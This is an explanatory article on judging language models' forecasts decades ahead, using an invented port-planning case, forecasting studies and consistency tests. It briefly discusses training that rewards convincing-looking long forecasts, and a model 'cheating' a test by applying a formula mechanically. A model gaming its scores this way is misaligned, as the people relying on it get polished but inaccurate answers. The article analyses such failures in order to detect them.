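# Getting language models to reason about consequences decades away

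## What it means to reason about consequences decades away

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on what is likely to follow the text so far. People ask these chatbots how much to save for a pension, whether to buy a house near a river and what a town should build. A good answer often depends on conditions twenty or forty years from now. Reasoning about consequences decades away means working out what could happen by a distant date, how likely it is, and what would follow from acting one way or another now. The horizon is the time between the answer and the date it concerns. Forecasts with a horizon of ten years or more count as long-range, under the definition that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used when it reviewed the record of old forecasts. It found it hard to learn much from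 them.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next fragment across an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The collection stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and pretraining teaches the model nothing about what happened afterwards, though a search tool can fetch newer pages. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. The score has to come soon after the answer. But some tasks take decades, as the AI Futures Project points out in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, and no amount of computing power can give a model endless practice at those. A forecast about 2056 can be scored today only on how convincing it looks. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*,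 imagines that this could produce a model whose distant forecasts are more polished than its near ones, and less accurate than its abilities allow.

The word "horizon" has other meanings in research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of successive decisions or actions needed to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Progress on long tasks is weak evidence that a model can reason well about the distant future, because a task such as fixing a bug may take hundreds of steps without requiring the model to think decades ahead. Estimating how busy a harbour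 will be in 2056 does require this, though it may take only one step.

### A port for 2056

Suppose a coastal city must decide in 2026 whether to build a container port meant to serve until 2056. In this invented example, the present harbour handles one million containers a year, and traffic has grown by 3% a year for a decade. Real ports also require planning over decades. According to Notteboom, in *Port Planning and Development*, master plans cover ten to thirty years, design and construction can take five years or more, and the finished structures may last 50 to 100 years.

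The city can predict some of what it needs to know fairly well. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, projects a likely rise in global mean sea level by 2050, relative to 1995–2014, of 0.15 to 0.23 metres if emissions are very low and 0.20 to 0.29 metres if they are very high. The ranges overlap. Future emissions become an important influence only after 2050, according to *IPCC Projection of Global Mean Sea Level Under Different SSPs* (the SSPs are scenarios of how society and its emissions might develop). By then the port is close to the end of its planned service, though its quay walls may stand for decades more.

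Cargo is much harder. According to Orszag's *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization*, New York spent the equivalent of billions of today's dollars rebuilding its piers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Shipping lines were then starting to pack goods into containers that a crane could lift straight from ship to truck. In 1960 more than 75% of the cargo entering the New York area came ashore in Manhattan or Brooklyn. By 1970 almost two thirds came in through New Jersey, where the planners of Port Elizabeth had designed for containers from the start. One Manhattan terminal, rebuilt in 1963, was effectively useless by the mid-1970s. *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) counts the container as a major contributor to the collapse of the city's industrial base.

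The pier-builders had a weak warning. The voyage that historians treat as the start of modern container shipping took place in 1956, but companies used boxes of different sizes and growth stayed slow until the American military, supplying its troops in Vietnam, made one size the norm. It is fair to expect a forecaster in 1958 to have considered what could make a pier useless before it wore out, though not to have been sure of containers.

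### Forecast, consequence analysis, advice

The city might ask a language model three kinds of question about its problem. It might ask for a forecast, such as how likely the port is to handle more than two million containers in 2056. It might ask for a consequence analysis, such as what follows by 2056 if it builds the large terminal. Or it might ask for advice on whether to build. In conversation people switch between these questions without noticing, and a model can do the same in its answer.

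Climate scientists have separate words for the first two. A climate prediction is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, according to the IPCC wording used in the *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* from CPUC, California's utilities regulator. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection* defines a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of future emissions, whose assumptions may never come true. The same distinction applies to the port. A forecast of traffic in 2056 has to allow for the chance that the city never builds the terminal, whereas a consequence analysis assumes the city builds it.

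The difference also matters for checking. If the city decides against the terminal, nobody will ever observe the effects it would have had. A model trained on a lot of text about busy ports with large terminals can also easily treat a correlation as an effect, because cities tend to build large terminals where they already expect traffic.

Advice requires both a forecast and a separate judgement of how much later benefits count against present costs. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, write the value of an option as V = λ(t) × r, where r is the size of the reward, t is the delay and λ is the weight an agent gives to a reward at that delay. Suppose the terminal costs $30 million now and brings a single benefit of $100 million in 2056. An agent that discounts the future at 3% a year values that benefit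 at 100/1.03³⁰, or about $41 million, and should build. With the same forecast but a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth about $13 million, and the agent should refuse.

Advice can also be good even if the forecast behind it is poor. Notteboom describes adaptive port planning, in which planners list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved wrong, choose figures to monitor, and decide in advance which values will trigger a change of plan. They may hold land in reserve in case a new shipping company arrives. A city that follows this method can start with a smaller terminal and wait longer before committing to a traffic figure for 2056.

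### How to score a forecast

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires a forecasting question about an event to come with a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the event happened, and a resolution date, when the outcome becomes known and someone can score the forecast. Old long-range forecasts often lack a resolution criterion. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can check without first deciding how accurate "reliable" is. It also cites a 1972 forecast that anyone can check, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The port question needs a rule that covers whether a forty-foot container counts once or twice, and how to resolve the question if the port merges with its neighbour or the office that counts containers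 closes in 2040.

A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Base rates depend on the time horizon. If storms shut comparable ports for a month or more in 2% of years, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such closure is about 10% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 45% over thirty (1 − 0.98³⁰).

Once questions resolve, the simplest check is calibration. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. The Brier score measures each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. These values are averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 that the port will pass two million containers scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers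 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the port passes two million and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it falls short. The two scores diverge at extreme probabilities. A wrong forecast of 0.99 gets 0.98 on the Brier score, close to its maximum of 1, and 4.6 on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. Both are "proper" scores, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.30.

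*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gives a real case of what false certainty costs. The study had language models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would reach completion, as about 75% of them did. Using the base rate for every trial earned a Brier score of 0.193. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate. A standard statistical correction to its probabilities brought that down to 0.148, so its answers did carry information, and overconfidence had buried it. (The study is an audit of how far remembered outcomes inflate such results, so its figures illustrate the scoring better than they measure foresight.)

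A good score can mean very little. Open Philanthropy gives the example of forecasting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, and points out that anyone can look perfectly calibrated by predicting a 50% chance of heads on fair coin flips. A score should be compared with that of a naive method on the same questions, such as extending the past trend in a straight line.

### Horizon collapse and justified caution

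Horizon collapse means answering a question about a distant date with content or probabilities that suit a near one, without a reason. A clear example would be giving a month-long storm closure a 10% chance by 2031 and the same 10% chance by 2056. A common cause is near-term extrapolation, which means projecting the current level or recent trend forward without considering what could change it. Notteboom warns port managers against this and urges them to look for the moments when a trend changes.

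A cautious forecast can look much like lazy extrapolation. A forecaster who knows little about 2056 *should* lean on base rates and give wide ranges, even though the result will be bland. Some evidence suggests that this approach works. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six forecasting models on ten economic variables from many countries. For variables that seem to return to a long-run average, a very simple model that moves each year's value part of the way back to that average appeared reasonably well calibrated at horizons of 10 and 25 years. For variables without that tendency, the model that performed well was a random walk, which in its basic version has a central forecast of no change. It differs from lazy extrapolation in the spread around that forecast, which grows with the square root of the horizon and so is about five and a half times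 as wide at thirty years as at one.

Suppose, then, that the city asks how likely the port is to handle more than two million containers in 2056. Suppose also that, of forty comparable ports with thirty years of records, eighteen doubled their traffic. A collapsed answer might run:

> I estimate about 90%. Traffic has grown by 3% a year for a decade, the two largest shipping lines have contracts until 2030, and if that growth continues, the port will pass two million around 2050.

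The arithmetic is correct, but the contracts end twenty-six years before the date in question, and the only other support is the trend itself. An answer of 90% could be defensible if it included some reason to think this port is safer than the twenty-two that failed to double, but this answer includes none.

A cautious answer:

> I think this port has about a 45% chance of doubling its traffic over thirty years. Eighteen of forty comparable ports did so, and I know nothing about this one that justifies moving far from that rate. My 80% range for its traffic in 2056 is 0.7 to 5 million containers.

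It's dull, and there is nothing wrong with it. A well-reasoned answer starts from the same place and goes further:

> I put the chance of passing two million by 2056 at about 44%. I started from the 45% for comparable ports. The biggest risk I can identify is that the main shipping line moves to a harbour that takes deeper ships, and I give that a 25% chance by 2056. If the line moves, the chance of passing two million is about 10%. If it stays, the chance is about 55%. Sea level hardly affects the estimate by 2056. Fewer calls by that line would be the first thing to change my mind.

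The sum is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.44, one percentage point from the cautious answer, so the two will have almost the same Brier score in 2056. But the city can use the longer answer's breakdown to evaluate dredging the channel. If dredging cut the chance of losing the line from 25% to 10%, the chance of passing two million would rise to about 50%, and the city could weigh that gain against the cost. The 25% may not be reliable, though. Language models write breakdowns like this fluently whether or not they know much about the subject, and it would be a bad sign if the model also gave a 25% chance of losing the line by 2031.

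## How far ahead people and models have predicted well

The city cannot wait until 2056 to learn whether a 25% chance of losing its main shipping line was a good estimate, but it can check how well anyone has forecast that far ahead. If the best human forecasters barely beat a base rate at twenty-five years, nobody should mark a language model down for giving the base rate, and a model's forecast that departs far from it needs justification.

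Few studies can be used to tell how far ahead people or models have predicted well. Open Philanthropy's review of old forecasts ran into vague wording, but some precise forecasts were also hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast said there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might settle it disagree substantially, and one of them starts counting at age 15. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely", which can mean very different levels of confidence. Nobody connected with the best-known studies seems to have gone back to check the forecasts, so it's unclear how hard the forecasters tried. Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of old forecasts, but had trouble learning from it, partly because the study treated every forecast as a guess at the year something would first happen.

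Open Philanthropy's reviewer thought two projects by the psychologist Philip Tetlock might come closest to a proper test of long-range forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament, most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. For the older project, Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock asked experts in the 1980s and 1990s for probabilities on precisely worded political questions, a few with horizons of 25 years. In the early results, expert accuracy declined at longer horizons, but by less than the reviewer had expected from hearing them sometimes cited as showing a decline toward chance within five years. As late as 2015, before the 25-year forecasts came due, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, beyond the very obvious.

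### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Each forecaster estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They spent roughly a minute on each country. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on nuclear weapons or, for the border questions, had written about secession and border disputes. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997. The rest were highly educated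 generalists.

A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reported the results as an area under the curve, or AUC. A government that had acted on every five-year forecast of 30% or more from the nuclear specialists would have caught 82% of the cases in which a country went nuclear, and raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases in which a country did not. A lower threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of cases caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

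The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. All of these figures are far above chance.

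The AUC measures only how well a forecaster ranked the cases, so halving every probability would not change it. The Brier score also depends on how large the probabilities are. The study compared the forecasters' Brier scores with those of two simple methods. One always forecasts no change. The other gives every case the same probability, the rate at which the event turned out to occur, which nobody could have known in advance.

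| Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear: base rate, known in hindsight | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Borders: base rate, known in hindsight | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
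| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

At five years, the nuclear specialists and the rule that nothing ever changes both had a Brier score of 0.02 (lower is better). At 25 years, the specialists scored 0.05 and the rule scored 0.12. The Brier score was little use for comparing them at five years because so few countries go nuclear in that time. The AUC was more useful, because a rule that gives every country the same probability scores 0.5. Any short-range test of a language model faces the problem that near-term extrapolation can look like skill until the world has had time to change.

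On borders, both groups scored 0.15, slightly better than the base rate's 0.17. The base rate was calculated with hindsight, which made it harder to beat.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a response that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, thinks the spread of nuclear weapons was much easier to predict than border changes because of "causal regularity", meaning how reliably the same causes lead to the same outcome. A country that wants a bomb needs the technology, the money and leaders who think it worth the sanctions, and a specialist can investigate each of those. Borders change for many different local reasons, so knowing a great deal about Quebec is little help with Eritrea. On this view, distance in time matters less than one might think. In Treisman's own research, the effect of economic development on whether countries become democracies is easier to predict over the long range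 than the short. He expects expertise to help most when causes are moderately regular, because amateurs also get the answer right when causes are very regular, and nobody does when they are very irregular.

In 1997, one forecaster wrote that plenty of states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster was worried about two exceptions: South Asia, where nationalism would outweigh any sanctions, and North Korea, which was five to ten years from a bomb. In the Middle East, the forecaster thought, Israel and the United States would obstruct any attempt to build one. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea first tested one in 2006. The researchers judge from the pattern of the forecasts that most of the nuclear specialists were thinking along these lines. The wider pattern matters because it is always possible to find one prescient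 note after the event.

### Were the questions too easy?

Sceptics complain that slow-moving variables make easy questions, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose them to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Their rule was that each variable should change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Easy cases raise the AUC. A forecaster who ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly, because they involve countries like Sweden that were never going to test a nuclear bomb, and guesses on the rest would get an AUC of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, close to the generalists' score at 25 years.

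The researchers reply that the specialists also did better on the hard cases under each of three definitions: the three countries that went nuclear, those three plus Iran, and those four plus Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first definition is a poor test because it favours anyone who gives high probabilities. Adding Iran, which did not go nuclear, makes the test fairer. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance over 25 years, higher than the generalists' 46%, but still did better across the four countries.

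A bigger worry is that the whole nuclear result depends on three countries, two of which, India and then Pakistan, held their tests in the same year. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, the lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02 on the Brier score. A nuclear war would have eliminated the specialists' lead on the question of whether one would happen. In 1997 they put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the generalists put it at 13%, and the specialists scored better because no war came. They may have understood the risk better, or everyone may have been lucky, and there's no way to tell which from a single run of history.

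The study shows that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it can't show how many such things there are and doesn't claim to.

It also reports how people adjust their forecasts for longer periods, which may matter more for judging language models than the accuracy figures. At a constant risk, a 10% chance over five years compounds to 41% over twenty-five. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more gave figures for longer periods that were below what compounding implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first impression, a mild human form of horizon collapse. The nuclear specialists came closest to the compounded figures.

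A forecast lower than the formula's result can still be correct. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a government is set on building a bomb. If it is, it has a 50% chance of succeeding in any five-year period, and if it isn't, it will never try. The chance over five years is again 10%, but over 25 years it is only about 19%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the government is set on building a bomb, and that doesn't change with time. A forecaster who gives 19% for this reason has thought about the later years, unlike one who gives 12% because 10% was the last number they wrote down.

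In the study, the average of enough people's forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base rate at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. At that horizon, a plain average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's private knowledge. The researchers suspect that by then most disagreement between forecasters is noise, which averaging removes. Beating a single expert at long range is therefore a fairly weak test of a model, and the average of many people's forecasts is a better comparison.

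### What a simple formula can do

Economic variables have much longer records than nuclear tests. The 2024 version of *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* used 136 series, each covering roughly 150 years, for variables such as growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. The economists fitted each of six statistical models to 48 years of data, used it to forecast the variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time.

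For variables such as growth, half of the hit rates for the model that assumes a gradual return to a long-run average were between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the random walk's hit rates were typically between 58% and 77% at 10 years. At 25 years they varied widely between series, though the model still seemed acceptable on other checks. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

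These results are encouraging, but two features of the test make them look stronger than they are. An average over 25 years is easier to forecast than the value in the final year, because booms and slumps partly cancel. The test also produced 78 forecasts of 25 years each for a typical country, but these overlap heavily, since only four 25-year periods or two 50-year periods fit end to end between 1919 and 2020.

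A formula that uses only a variable's past values can give reliable ranges for some economic quantities 25 years ahead. A language model should be able to do at least as well. If its range for average growth up to 2051 is much narrower than the formula's, it should be able to explain what additional information justifies the difference. For forecasts further ahead, towards fifty years, there is no proven method to compare it against.

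### Language models over weeks and months

Language models have no comparable forecasting record. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody can check a ten-year forecast it made that day until late 2032. Researchers can partly work around this by testing models on past decades or in simulated worlds, but nearly all the results from forecasting real future events cover much shorter periods.

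The best-known live comparison of people and models is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It poses questions in rounds and scores the answers as the questions resolve. Nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so the models can't have seen them in training, as Epoch AI points out. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from databases of things like share prices, interest rates and armed conflicts. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them. Horizons range from a week to ten years, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with a proven record of top accuracy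 in forecasting tournaments.

The benchmark reports accuracy from 0 to 100, calculated as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score. Always answering 50% gives a B of 0.25 and an accuracy score of 50. Because entrants answer different questions, the institute first adjusts B for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's price, so a forecaster can rank above the market only by being more accurate than it.

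The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. With p-values this high, the data can't separate the systems from the superforecasters, but that doesn't prove they are equally good. The institute added that its results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

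Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which objects mainly to the human baseline, a single round of forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update, though research on forecasting tournaments shows that they do better in teams. The AI systems keep improving and answer different questions, and only a statistical adjustment links their results to the superforecasters'. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its point is fair. The institute itself had listed the ageing baseline among its caveats and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

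The best evidence that the parity result doesn't depend on stale human forecasts comes from a regular tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is no detectable difference (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the summer of 2026.

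Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question. This objection is harder to dismiss, and it matters more for long-range forecasting. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it was more or less copying them. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market prices shown to entrants and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The humans saw the prices too, and at least one of them wrote that the market looked about right.

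ForecastBench also runs a set of basic models with and without the market price. Without it they scored 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. These figures suggest that the price contributes a lot. They don't show that Cassi's system would do badly without it, because the basic models lack the search tools and other components of the top entries. No busy market covers container traffic in 2056, so a model would have to answer the city's question without that help.

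Very little of this evidence concerns the distant future. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly the shortest ones. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and 57 had resolved by August 2026. Those still open should include the longest, since any ten-year question from that round comes due in 2034. The long questions that resolve early are a skewed sample, because a question such as "Will this happen before 2034?" can resolve early only if the event happens. Many of the market questions were also close to settled before anyone answered them, with half priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

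Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had even shorter horizons. It collected forecasts from 7 January on events that would resolve by the end of May, so no question had a horizon of more than about five months. Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement nor the replies to it give separate scores for models at horizons of a year or more.

### From months to decades

In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were roughly as accurate about 375 days before a question closed as they were at about 125 days. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. Open Philanthropy thought these results were at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. A later tournament covers a slightly longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines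 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

So general forecasting skill seems to hold up for predictions a year ahead, and perhaps three. At 25 years the only evidence is the study of nuclear weapons and borders, where the people who did better early on tended to keep doing better. The nuclear specialists' advantage in AUC even grew, from 0.05 at five years to 0.08 at twenty-five. This is the best reason to think that a language model's success at predicting a few months ahead is some evidence of how well it would predict decades ahead. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth in error and extended it. On that curve, shortly after fifty years, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists still do better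 than that at a hundred years. But the curve is fitted to three horizons, and these later results are extrapolations.

There are also reasons to expect that skill at short-range forecasting won't carry over to long-range forecasting. A good forecast for next month often comes from finding the latest news and slightly adjusting a market price, while a good forecast for 2056 depends on choosing the right comparison cases and thinking about what could break the trend. A system can be excellent at the first and mediocre at the second, and the questions developers use to train forecasting models also mostly resolve quickly. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the forecasters who do best in ordinary times are the most vulnerable when something extraordinary happens. This matters more over thirty years, when a forecaster should expect a few such events, than over five months, when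 they are rare.

Even reasonable judgements about AI can go out of date quickly. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and suspected that they might be the wrong tool. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, took back the suspicion a year later, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition. (He now works with an AI forecasting company, which may make him keener on the technology, but the leaderboard is public.) He still thinks he was probably right about the models of 2025, but his guess about how they would develop was wrong. Results on slow-changing variables such as borders are therefore little reason to trust forecasts about a subject that changes as fast as AI.

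Most of the live tests also use the wrong kind of question for a city making a decision. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, takes it as settled that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and asks how much that success will fade on other kinds. Conditional forecasts are first on Alexander's list, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The political scientist Paul Poast made a similar complaint about human forecasting in response to the 25-year study. A government told there's a 30% chance of Iran going nuclear would much rather know what would raise or lower that chance. Similarly, the city wants to know how much dredging the channel would cut the risk of losing its main shipping line. A model's success on yes-or-no questions about next month is only indirect evidence that it can answer that.

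The fair standard for the port therefore depends on the part of the answer being judged. Sea level follows fairly regular physical causes, so a model that strays from the published range for 2050 without a good reason has made a mistake. The shipping line's decision looks more like a border dispute, with many possible causes that differ between harbours. For that decision, the model should start from how often comparable ports have lost their main customer, give a higher chance for 2056 than for 2031, and give a wide range. If it does only slightly better than the base rate, it will have done about as well as the border specialists did at 25 years.

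## Testing a long-range forecast before the date arrives

Nobody can score a forecast about 2056 yet, but some bad forecasts can be detected now. A model may give nearly the same probability for 2031 and 2056, or give a range for 2056 that is only wide enough for a forecast of next year. A city that wants a forecast about its port can check for these signs by asking a model several related questions and comparing the answers. A model that passes these tests can still be wrong about the port, because consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. A failure is more informative, provided the city first rules out good reasons a careful forecaster might have for giving the same answers.

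(Simulated worlds, like those of Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, give outcomes at once, as do past decades, but neither covers the city's own question.)

### Change only the date

You can ask the model for the chance that the port's yearly traffic falls below half its 2026 level at any point by the end of 2031, then ask again in separate conversations for 2036 and 2056, changing only the year. Suppose the answers are 20%, 24% and 28%.

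The probabilities rise, as they must, because a fall by 2031 also counts as a fall by 2056. Converting them to hazard rates shows whether they rise enough. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the chance that the event has not happened is S₁ at one date and S₂ n years later, the average hazard rate in between is −ln(S₂/S₁)/n.

| Period | Chance of having escaped, start to end | Hazard rate per year |
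|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2031 | 100% to 80% | 4.5% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 80% to 76% | 1.0% |
| 2036 to 2056 | 76% to 72% | 0.27% |

These answers imply that the risk in a single year of the 2040s is about a sixteenth of next year's. If the hazard rate had stayed at 4.5% a year, the chance by 2056 would be about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶).

People fail this test too. Tetlock's team asked one group of ordinary forecasters how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. The answers were 40% and 41%. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, and the second figure is close to the 28% that a constant risk of 15% every three months would imply.

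A falling hazard can be right, though, as it was for the government that might or might not be set on building a bomb. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks. The fragile cases fail early, so the sturdy ones remain. This port might have a 23.5% chance of being fragile, perhaps because its main shipping line is already planning to leave. If a fragile port has an 80% chance of losing half its traffic in any five-year period and a sturdy one has a 1% chance, a careful forecaster could give the three answers that looked like a mistake: 20% by 2031, 24% by 2036 and 28% by 2056.

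One more question, asked in a new conversation, helps to tell the two apart: if it is 2036 and traffic has never fallen below half, what is the chance that it does so by 2056? The model's original answers, 24% by 2036 and 28% by 2056, imply 4/76, or about 5%. If those answers reflect a judgment that the danger is concentrated in the next few years, the new answer should be close to 5%, and the model should be able to explain what makes those years dangerous. If it gives 30% instead, its own figures imply 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.30, or about 47% by 2056, which contradicts its original 28%.

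The question needs careful wording because hazard arithmetic applies only to events that can happen at any moment, which *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) separates from events fixed to a date. The chance that traffic is below half *in* 2056 can reasonably be lower than the chance for 2036, because ports recover. The form of the question also matters. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years produced later forecasts than those who gave years for fixed probabilities. In the 2023 round, their combined forecast for a 50% chance of machines matching humans at all tasks was 2047, but for full automation of all occupations, which sounds similar, it was 2116. A shift that large could easily hide the effect of the date, so the city should not ask for a probability in one conversation and a year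 in the next.

A test needs more than two dates to show how a model's forecasts depend on the date. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models choose between short-term and long-term options, Claude models picked the long-term one 0 to 3% of the time at every stated horizon under ten years, and 99% of the time at ten. These were choices rather than forecasts, but they show that a model can respond strongly to a date by applying a cutoff. A test that compared only five years with thirty would have missed the cutoff.

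The easiest way to cheat is to apply the constant-hazard formula to every question. A model that did so would answer 74% for 2056 without reasoning about the port. Including questions for which a constant hazard is wrong would reveal this. For example, the chance that a quay wall needs replacing should rise faster than the formula implies, because walls age.

### Check how the ranges widen

One test is to ask the model for ranges at two horizons and check whether they are consistent. Suppose its 90% range for traffic one year ahead is 4% either side of its central forecast. If traffic follows a random walk, the spread grows with the square root of the horizon, so the range at thirty years should be 4% × √30, or about ±22%. A range of ±10% for 2056, thirty years ahead, would then be too narrow. It would fit a date only about six years away, since (10/4)² = 6.25.

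The ±22% range is too narrow if the forecaster is unsure of the trend. Traffic has grown by 3% a year, but suppose the true long-run rate could be anything from 2% to 4%. This hardly affects next year's forecast, where the combined range is √(4² + 1²), or ±4.1%. Over thirty years, however, an error of one percentage point a year adds up to about 30%, and the combined range is √(22² + 30²), or about ±37%. (With changes this large, the calculation should strictly use logarithms, which gives a range from about 31% below the central forecast to 45% above it.) A short-range test therefore shows very little of the uncertainty about the trend, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the thirty-year forecast.

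A forecast's range should stop widening if the quantity returns to a long-run average. If 90% of each year's deviation carries over to the next, the range levels off at 4%/√(1 − 0.9²), or about ±9%, so ±10% is fine. The port's growth rate may behave like this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* suggests that economic growth does. The port's total traffic probably doesn't, because a shipping line that has left doesn't gradually return.

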